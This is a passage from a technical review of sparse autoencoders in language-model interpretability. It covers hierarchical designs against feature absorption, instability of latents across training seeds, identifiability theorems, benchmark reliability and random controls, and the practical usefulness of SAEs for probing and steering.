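*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It arranges latents in layers, and each specific latent may have a parent in an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only when its parent fires, so a labrador latent whose parent is the dog latent cannot fire in its place. During training, the method periodically gives dead latents new parents. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had roughly as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

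The good reconstruction is surprising because, under Dorrell's theorem, an optimal dictionary doesn't contain the kind of pair a Tree SAE requires. One possible explanation is that ordinary TopK training ends well short of its optimum. Another is that the tree helps the encoder, since each latent's firing can depend on another latent as well as on its own reading. Dorrell's result also assumes a size penalty and an ideal encoder, and Tree SAEs have neither.

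Tree SAEs have more dead latents than the other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to their rigid structure. The rule also ensures only that parent and child fire together, not that their meanings are related. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent for times of day and days of the week that also fired weakly on political words. A latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" always fired alongside it, so it looked like a special case of the time latent. A latent with the wrong parent could still absorb the concept it belongs under.

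Cao and colleagues also tested SAEs that use matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time as gradient pursuit does. These had the best reconstruction of all the designs but clearly more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. Sun, Wang and Hu found that optimising the code separately for each activation made absorption less severe. The two studies used different searches and training methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Cao and colleagues' result shows that a more accurate encoder doesn't reliably fix absorption.

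### What Matryoshka dictionaries trade for absorption

A Matryoshka SAE has several nested dictionaries and is trained on the sum of their reconstruction errors. In Jin and colleagues' version, the dictionaries contain the first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents and the full set of 65,536, and each of these dictionaries must reconstruct every activation on its own. The early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts, and the later ones can add detail.

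This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the dog example contains only the dog latent. If that latent fires on labradors, the dictionary misses only the labrador component, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it doesn't fire on them, the dictionary misses the whole activation on those tokens, and the error doubles to 0.2. A labrador latent in the larger dictionary can't reduce this error. The penalty applies only between nested dictionaries, so absorption can still lower the loss when a general latent and a specific latent enter at the same level.

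Matryoshka SAEs lose some reconstruction accuracy, although the loss in Jin and colleagues' tests was small and did not appear at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The additional reconstructions also require more computation. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that latents within the same nested dictionary can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

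A less visible drawback is that the inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. If the smallest dictionary has only a dog latent, tilting that latent towards the labrador direction reduces the dictionary's error from 0.1 to as little as 0.059. Some tilt still reduces the total error when training also counts the error of the full dictionary. If a second latent corrects the full dictionary's reconstruction of labradors, a tilt of about 13 degrees reduces the sum of the two errors from 0.1 to 0.076. The objective that keeps the dog latent firing on labradors therefore also rewards mixing some of the labrador direction into it.

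The absorption score would not detect this hedging, because it checks whether the general latent fires and not whether its direction is correct. Part of Matryoshka's advantage over the other designs may therefore come from replacing absorption with hedging. Measuring the size of that part would require data with known features, or a test of how much each general latent points towards its own special cases.

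## Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next

SAE training starts from random numbers, which are set by a value called the seed. Two SAEs with the same width, data and settings can learn different latents if their seeds differ. A latent that appears with only one seed is a poor candidate for a feature of the model, even if its meaning looks clear.

### Matching latents across dictionaries

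Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers pair them by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Most studies count 0.7 or more as a match. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity that high. But 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

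The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. A stricter rule uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice seems to matter little, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got nearly identical sets of matched latents with both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

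### Why the estimates run from 94 to 30 per cent

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of equal width for GPT-2 small and found a match for 94 per cent of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found matches for only 42 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768 for Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in one of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

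Both studies used a similarity threshold of 0.7, but Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to pass the threshold and give the same match. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap, because they found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

The SAE's design matters more. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a size penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on one layer of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents in each SAE. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent.

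| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with size penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with size penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs were more stable but reconstructed activations less well. Poor reconstruction can't be the whole reason for their stability, because the SAEs in the second and third rows explain almost the same variance but differ ninefold in unstable latents. Raising k also made TopK SAEs less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. A stricter threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every design but didn't change how the designs ranked.

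Studies disagree about whether TopK SAEs are less stable. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note that Song and colleagues (2025) found them more consistent than standard SAEs, and that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

Width also contributes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries for the same model. But they trained every width on the same 8 billion tokens, so the wider ones were probably further from convergence, and insufficient training may explain some of the effect. The language model's effect is harder to isolate. Overlap was much lower for Llama than for smaller models even at the same ratio of latents to dimensions, but the Llama dictionary also had far more latents. Nobody has gone from the GPT-2 setting to the Llama setting one change at a time, so we can't tell precisely how much of the gap each cause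 explains.

Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs for Pythia. About 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same 58 per cent chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1 per cent would have gone unmatched in all eight. Latents therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. Some unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run evidently misses some interpretable latents. However, interpretability is weak evidence here, since even nearly random dictionaries can score well on it, as Shi and colleagues note.

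### Transplanting latents between widths

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one, a method they call stitching.

Transplanting a latent into the narrow dictionary reduces the reconstruction error if the latent carries information the dictionary lacks, but usually increases it if the dictionary already covers that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice. The latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary predicted the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. For Gemma 2 2B the threshold was about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in every model.

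Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so some of that error came from missing features, not only from describing known features too coarsely.

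The remaining latents mostly represented the same information as the narrow dictionary in a different form. Leask and colleagues could swap groups of them for their counterparts in the narrow dictionary, which usually reduced the number of active latents. By alternating additions and swaps, they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, and the error fell on average at each stage.

Some latents in the wider dictionaries each resembled several latents from the narrower ones. A sparsity objective favours such combinations if the dictionary has room for them, because one latent for "blue square" can replace separate latents for the colour and the shape. The combined vectors for name and order in GPT-2 small are another example. Combined latents like these result from the objective and are not basic units.

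### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE described each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany, famous people and a few other topics. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

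The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar latent from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the directions only slightly less well. This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries overlap with combinations of latents from narrow ones.

The decomposition is weaker evidence that those latents are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in their directions, and the rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also doesn't show that the language model computes with the parts. The model might represent Einstein as a separate unit whose direction partly aligns with those of related concepts.

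Together, the two tests are evidence against the idea that some dictionary width yields the one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

A latent can fail to reappear because it was noise, or because another run learned different directions for the same part of the activations. For example, if a feature can lie anywhere on a circle, three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, and so can the same three latents turned by 60 degrees. If the data cover the circle evenly, the two sets have exactly the same loss. But every latent in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

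Matching can also hide this kind of arbitrariness. With 24 latents evenly spaced around the circle, any rotated copy has a latent within 7.5 degrees of each original, so all of them match even though their positions are just as arbitrary.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared structure of this kind in 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in seed. The directions of the unstable latents were spread over the equivalent of 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The main dimensions of the unstable region in one run also captured the unstable directions of other runs well, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost equally well on another. The region therefore recurs across runs even though the individual unstable latents do not. But it covers more than half of the dimensions, so finding it again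 is much less informative than finding the same plane again.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Many unstable latents responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

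Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make latents unstable. Rotation of the latents within the plane can't fully explain the low rate, because even three latents spaced evenly around the plane and rotated at random would match about three-quarters of the time. The SAEs were probably also mixing directions from the plane with other features, or covering the plane unevenly.

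### Archetypal SAEs and their shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and others proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a remedy for instability, and reported much more stable dictionaries for vision models. The method groups the activations into clusters and finds the centre of each. Every latent's direction must then be a weighted average of these fixed centres, or close to such an average, which ties the dictionary to the data.

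Brzozowski and Chung traced the reported stability to the decoder's starting weights. The clustering gives the same centres in every run, and each latent starts at one of them, so two runs begin with identical decoders. Their agreement at the end may only mean that training did not separate them. The original comparison did vary the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but the stability measure used only the decoder.

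To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between pairs of runs on Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. They defined distance as one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest latent, averaged over the dictionary. For archetypal SAEs with the shared start, the distance stayed at zero. With random starts, it fell to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this setting, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence to a common dictionary.

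Brzozowski and Chung also found that the measure makes dictionaries look more alike than they are when their directions stay near the average activation. This average is large in both language and vision models, so the cluster centres all point partly the same way. The average similarity between different centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for the vision model DINOv2, and it dropped to almost zero once they subtracted the average activation. Fel and his co-authors describe a preprocessing step that would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

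These tests undermine the evidence that archetypal SAEs are stable, but directions tied to real data may still be valuable for other reasons. The same caution applies to other comparisons between dictionaries that share a seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain why another group was so successful at matching latents between Gemma Scope's layers.

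### When several codes fit equally well

Even two runs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents for the same input. Suppose a dictionary for a plane has latents along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and at most two can be active at once. The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the first latent plus 3 times the second, but also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both combinations are exact and use two latents, so squared error and the limit of two don't determine which one a run uses.

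*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well, uses no more than the permitted number of latents, and activates different ones on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries. The dictionary in the proof is unusual because all its latents lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. The proof also allows latents to take negative values, which ordinary latents can't.

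A size penalty would break the tie in the example, since the first code totals 6 and the second about 4.5. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs are so stable. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that extra constraints remove some of the nearly equivalent solutions.

The paper's remedy is to require that all the latents that fire on either of any two tokens have directions nearly at right angles to each other. More exactly, any code that uses only those latents must have nearly the same length as the activation it produces. The four latents above fail badly, because the difference between the two codes is a long code that produces zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that if two SAEs meet this condition and both reconstruct almost every activation closely, they have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to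 zero as the reconstruction error does.

The proof also assumes enough variety in which latents fire together and in the values they take. When the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

Several of these conditions are doubtful for real models. Latents that tile a curved feature are far from orthogonal to one another, and current dictionaries have substantial reconstruction error. The variety condition also requires that, for every latent, some two tokens can share that latent and no other. A labrador latent that fires only alongside the dog latent violates this, because any two tokens that share the labrador latent also share the dog latent. If absorption stops the dog latent from firing on labradors, the condition can hold, and the theorem can then guarantee that every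 run finds the same absorbing dictionary, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the latents are correct.

Three changes to TopK SAEs made dictionaries from different seeds nearly identical on artificial data, but no more similar on Pythia-160M. The artificial data had 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions, and ordinary TopK SAEs trained on it had an average matched similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative values, penalising overlapping directions and giving the encoder several steps raised this to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK scored 0.81 and the version with all three changes scored 0.80, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Allowing negative values without the other changes gave the highest similarity, 0.87.

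Codes were less stable than directions. On a typical Pythia token, two TopK SAEs with 40 active latents each shared only about 23. When the codes could include negative values, they shared about 31. The paper attributes the remaining instability mainly to optimisation, but its results on real data don't rule out the possibility that the theorem's conditions fail.

### What the recovery theorems assume

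Recovery theorems give conditions under which a dictionary finds the true features, which is a higher standard than agreement between runs. The theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* requires very sparse features and widely spaced directions. It guarantees a unique solution only if the dictionary also has exactly as many latents as there are features, and nobody knows that number for a real model.

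The same paper also analyzes features that occur together. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions along the same axis. Those two mostly cancel, so an optimal SAE assigns the three features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature look strongest. This happens without a sparsity penalty, so it is a different problem from the shrinkage in early SAEs. The proposed remedy changes the objective to give less weight to errors in dimensions that mix more features. It improved interpretability in experiments, but it can't restore information that has cancelled out completely.

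Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network would represent the true variables in a form that an SAE could use. They study an idealised classifier whose labels depend on weighted sums of these variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as there are independent sums, then at the optimum, the part of its activation that affects the labels is a linear function of the variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, which violates the linearity assumption behind SAEs.

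The variables can outnumber the dimensions, but recovering each one then requires that at most k are ever active at once and that no combination of up to 2k variables cancels to zero. The second condition ensures that each activation has only one explanation with k or fewer variables, because subtracting one such explanation from another would give a combination that cancels. Twenty features in a plane fail this condition for any k above 1, because any three directions in a plane can cancel if some have negative weights.

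This result still assumes that the directions are known. An SAE must also learn them, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training finds them. Zhou and Klindt did recover the variables with dictionary learning on artificial data.

### How much instability more training removes

According to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, two runs on different amounts of data need the same objective, enough data and training that reaches the optimum to converge to the same dictionary, and every optimal solution must contain the same directions. More training can provide the data and reach the optimum, but it can't make the optimal solutions share the same directions.

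Training on too little data causes some of the instability. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match. After 5 million tokens, 2 per cent of latents matched, and after 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction at 50 million tokens was already close to that of the full run, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have settled.

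These runs may have shared a starting point. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen if the runs had started independently. If the runs did share a starting point, the percentages overstate how well independent runs would agree, though agreement still improved with more data.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed properly and trained for much longer. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off, dropping only from about 10 per cent at 1 billion tokens to about 8 per cent at 10 billion. The stable share was still rising slowly, which suggests that latents between the two extremes continue to benefit from training.

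Paulo and Belrose attribute instability to the many local optima in which training can get stuck. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that it also arises because different dictionaries can have nearly the same loss. The team pooled the directions from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, so the loss barely favors an unstable dictionary over a stable one. Some latents moved to directions that recur less often during this training, so a stable starting point doesn't guarantee a stable result.

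The instability that remains after long training therefore looks mostly like a failure of the training objective. Adding a size penalty, or giving more weight to directions in which activations vary little, has so far made dictionaries more stable but reconstruction worse. Pooling avoids most of that loss in reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs and can keep a direction that appears only because every run makes the same mistake.

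## Quality scores and practical tests of dictionaries

Neither low reconstruction error nor agreement between runs establishes that a dictionary has found real features, so researchers have devised other tests of quality. Some of these give high scores to dictionaries with partly random components, and one ranks a perfect dictionary below about a third of the imperfect ones. Tests of practical use are less likely to give misleading results, and SAEs have so far done worse than simpler methods on most of them.

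### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests that have become the field's standard set. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, and another measures absorption. The other six work as follows:

- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other passages will.
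- Sparse probing: a probe tries to detect a labelled concept, such as sentiment, from only the one or few latents most related to it.
- RAVEL: the tester copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
- Unlearning: the tester suppresses latents related to biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.
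- Spurious correlation removal: a probe has learned to recognise professions partly by gender. The tester turns off the latents most related to gender and measures how much the probe improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation: the tester turns off the latents for one profession and checks that only the probe for that profession gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven dictionary designs. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight tests, although TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately. Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better and scored higher on automated interpretability, but they usually had more absorption, and most designs became worse with width at removing spurious correlations. All widths had the same amount of training data, so the widest dictionaries may have been further from convergence.

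### Controls with random directions

A high score means little if a dictionary can get it without learning features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with three controls. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. In the third, the encoder directions stay random while the rest of the SAE learns.

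The paper's main comparison gives the controls 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained dictionaries. The scores are 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the last two pairs use different controls, and no single control does this well throughout. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token:

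| | Trained | Decoder near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across three layers of two language models, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than controls in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

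RAVEL averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, so the 0.55 for a random decoder is only slightly better than doing nothing. At the other two layers, even trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so the test can't distinguish good dictionaries from random ones there.

The second control matched the trained dictionary on RAVEL, but its directions can learn more than "near random" suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a latent can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Its encoder can also learn when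 the feature is present. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.9 and then 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68, so the permitted movement probably matters.

A random decoder is a weak control for probing and automated interpretability because neither test uses the decoder. When Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope dictionary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the scores on those two tests hardly changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

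Chanin also tested a dictionary with random weights and the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.74 on probing with five latents, compared with 0.86 for the real dictionary, and 0.69 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will have some that match a concept by chance. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds a random dictionary's score.

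### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also directly measured how many features dictionaries recover, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four dictionary designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of which were among the most common features.

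When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. TopK's success rules out a structural limit on SAEs in this case, so the other designs must have failed because of their training or objectives. TopK lost this advantage on real activations, where its random controls again scored close to the trained version.

Trained dictionaries clearly beat random ones on some task-specific tests. Makelov and colleagues used a sentence-completion task about Mary and John to test whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with random decoders did much worse on this test than trained ones.

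They also review a 2024 study of a model trained on chess games, where the position on the board is known. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents, while dictionaries trained on a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.01. Since the dictionaries were trained in both cases, the difference is good evidence that the latents reflect something the chess model had learned. However, linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some information in the activations.

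### Noise and errors in the scores

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its scores. One is sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit had three parts:

- Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds, so any variation was noise.
- Chanin followed the scores of four BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries through training. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the dictionaries' average scores, divided by how much one dictionary's score fluctuates between checkpoints.
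- Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on artificial data with known features, and checked whether those with more accurate directions scored higher.

| | Variation between reruns | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | 5.4 to 6.6 | not tested |
| Sparse probing | 0.3 to 1.2% | 1.8 to 4.2 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL (main score) | 0.2% | 2.6 | not testable |
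| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 1.8 | not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal | 3 to 6% | 1.5 to 3.9 | −0.64 to 0.65 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 3 to 39% | 1.1 to 3.9 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

The ranges cover different numbers of latents. Reconstruction error had a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.2, far above that of any of these scores. The artificial data contain no words, so Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features.

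Even a fairly stable score can be too noisy for a close comparison. For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to indicate a real difference. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the main comparison of random and trained dictionaries is smaller than that.

The problem is worse when the dictionaries are similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant did best for each seed.

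Spurious correlation removal had more serious faults. At its usual setting, which turns off ten latents, its score fell during training for both BatchTopK dictionaries. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary with the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features, one per latent. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, even though it contained every feature the test used. This is possibly because a perfect dictionary represents the spurious feature with only one or two latents, so the test also turns off others that the probe may need. When the test turned off 500 latents, more accurate dictionaries tended to score lower.

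Chanin recommends against using this test or targeted probe perturbation. Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five tests, including these two, so their overall lead is less certain than it looked, but their low absorption doesn't depend on either test. Sparse probing tracked accuracy better but couldn't distinguish the better dictionaries from each other. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

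Training better dictionaries won't fix these problems, because they are flaws in the measurements. More datasets and repeated runs can reduce the noise, and sae-probes is already an improvement, but these changes would not fix a test that gives high scores for the wrong thing.

### Detecting concepts with latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help to build probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and other probes on the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents that differed most between the two classes.

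An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can help a probe only by making the information easier to learn from, which should matter most when the training data are poor. The researchers therefore trained probes on as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, or reversed up to half of the labels. They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data, such as translated text.

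A researcher who tries many SAE probes may find one that wins by luck, so for scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method. They chose first from five ordinary methods, then from the same five plus SAE probes. On separate test data, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average, however scarce or unbalanced the data. Validation data would be misleading with noisy labels or shifted data, so there they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

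Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used only the last token of a text, and on 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

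A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent never fired on the French phrase.

SAE probes did better on a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote by three language models suggested that 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. On those examples, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than either logistic regression or a probe using 128 latents did. This may be because the SAE learned the latent without labels, so wrong labels couldn't distort its direction. However, researchers could also find many of the wrong labels with logistic regression, so they didn't need an SAE to notice the problem.

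There was little sign that better dictionaries would change the overall result. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Dictionary width made little difference. Dictionaries with more active latents did better, as did probes that used more latents, but both changes make a probe harder to interpret.

### Steering with latents

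Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to change its output. To steer with a latent, a researcher sets it to a chosen value, decodes the result and adds back whatever the original reconstruction missed. This adds the latent's direction, multiplied by the change in its value, to the original activation. For example, raising a latent from 20 to 100 moves the activation by 80 times the latent's direction. Reconstruction error therefore cancels out, but a wrong direction still makes steering worse.

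*AxBench* (2025) compares methods of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAEs did worse than both asking for the concept in the prompt and steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts.

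In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that the benchmark used the wrong latents. The benchmark relied on existing descriptions written by language models, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They required a latent to fire often in posts with a tag such as "baseball" and rarely in others, discarded latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

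Latents chosen this way scored close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but below prompting. This is good evidence that poor selection caused much of the original failure. It doesn't show that a user could steer towards any concept they choose, because the method keeps only the concepts that the dictionary represents best. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting is unfair because developers train models to follow instructions, but that advantage still matters to a user who wants the concept in the answer.

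### What a latent fires on and what it causes

Even an accurate description of when a latent fires may not predict its effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar words. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other did not change it. The second latent mostly fed into later latents for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when researchers asked about the code for green.

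These latents came from cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict the outputs of several layers instead of rebuilding one activation. To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group, and scored each ranking from 0 (right latent first) to 1 (right latent last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

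Describing each latent only by the passages that activate it most strongly, which is the usual method, gave an average of 0.457, barely better than guessing among similar latents. Adding each latent's strongest downstream connections improved the average to 0.381, and also adding the words it promotes gave 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

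Descriptions can also be wrong about when a latent fires. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

### Removing a spurious cue

SAEs might be more useful when labelled data can't separate two properties. If every doctor in a training set is male and every nurse is female, a probe for profession may rely on gender, since gender fits the labels equally well. An SAE trained on other text may have separate latents for gender, which a researcher could find and turn off.

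Marks and colleagues used this idea in their SHIFT experiment, removing an unwanted cue from a classifier by turning off the SAE latents that carried it. This is one of the few cases where an SAE performed a practical task that doesn't reduce to ordinary probing. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that this and the other positive results each come from a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

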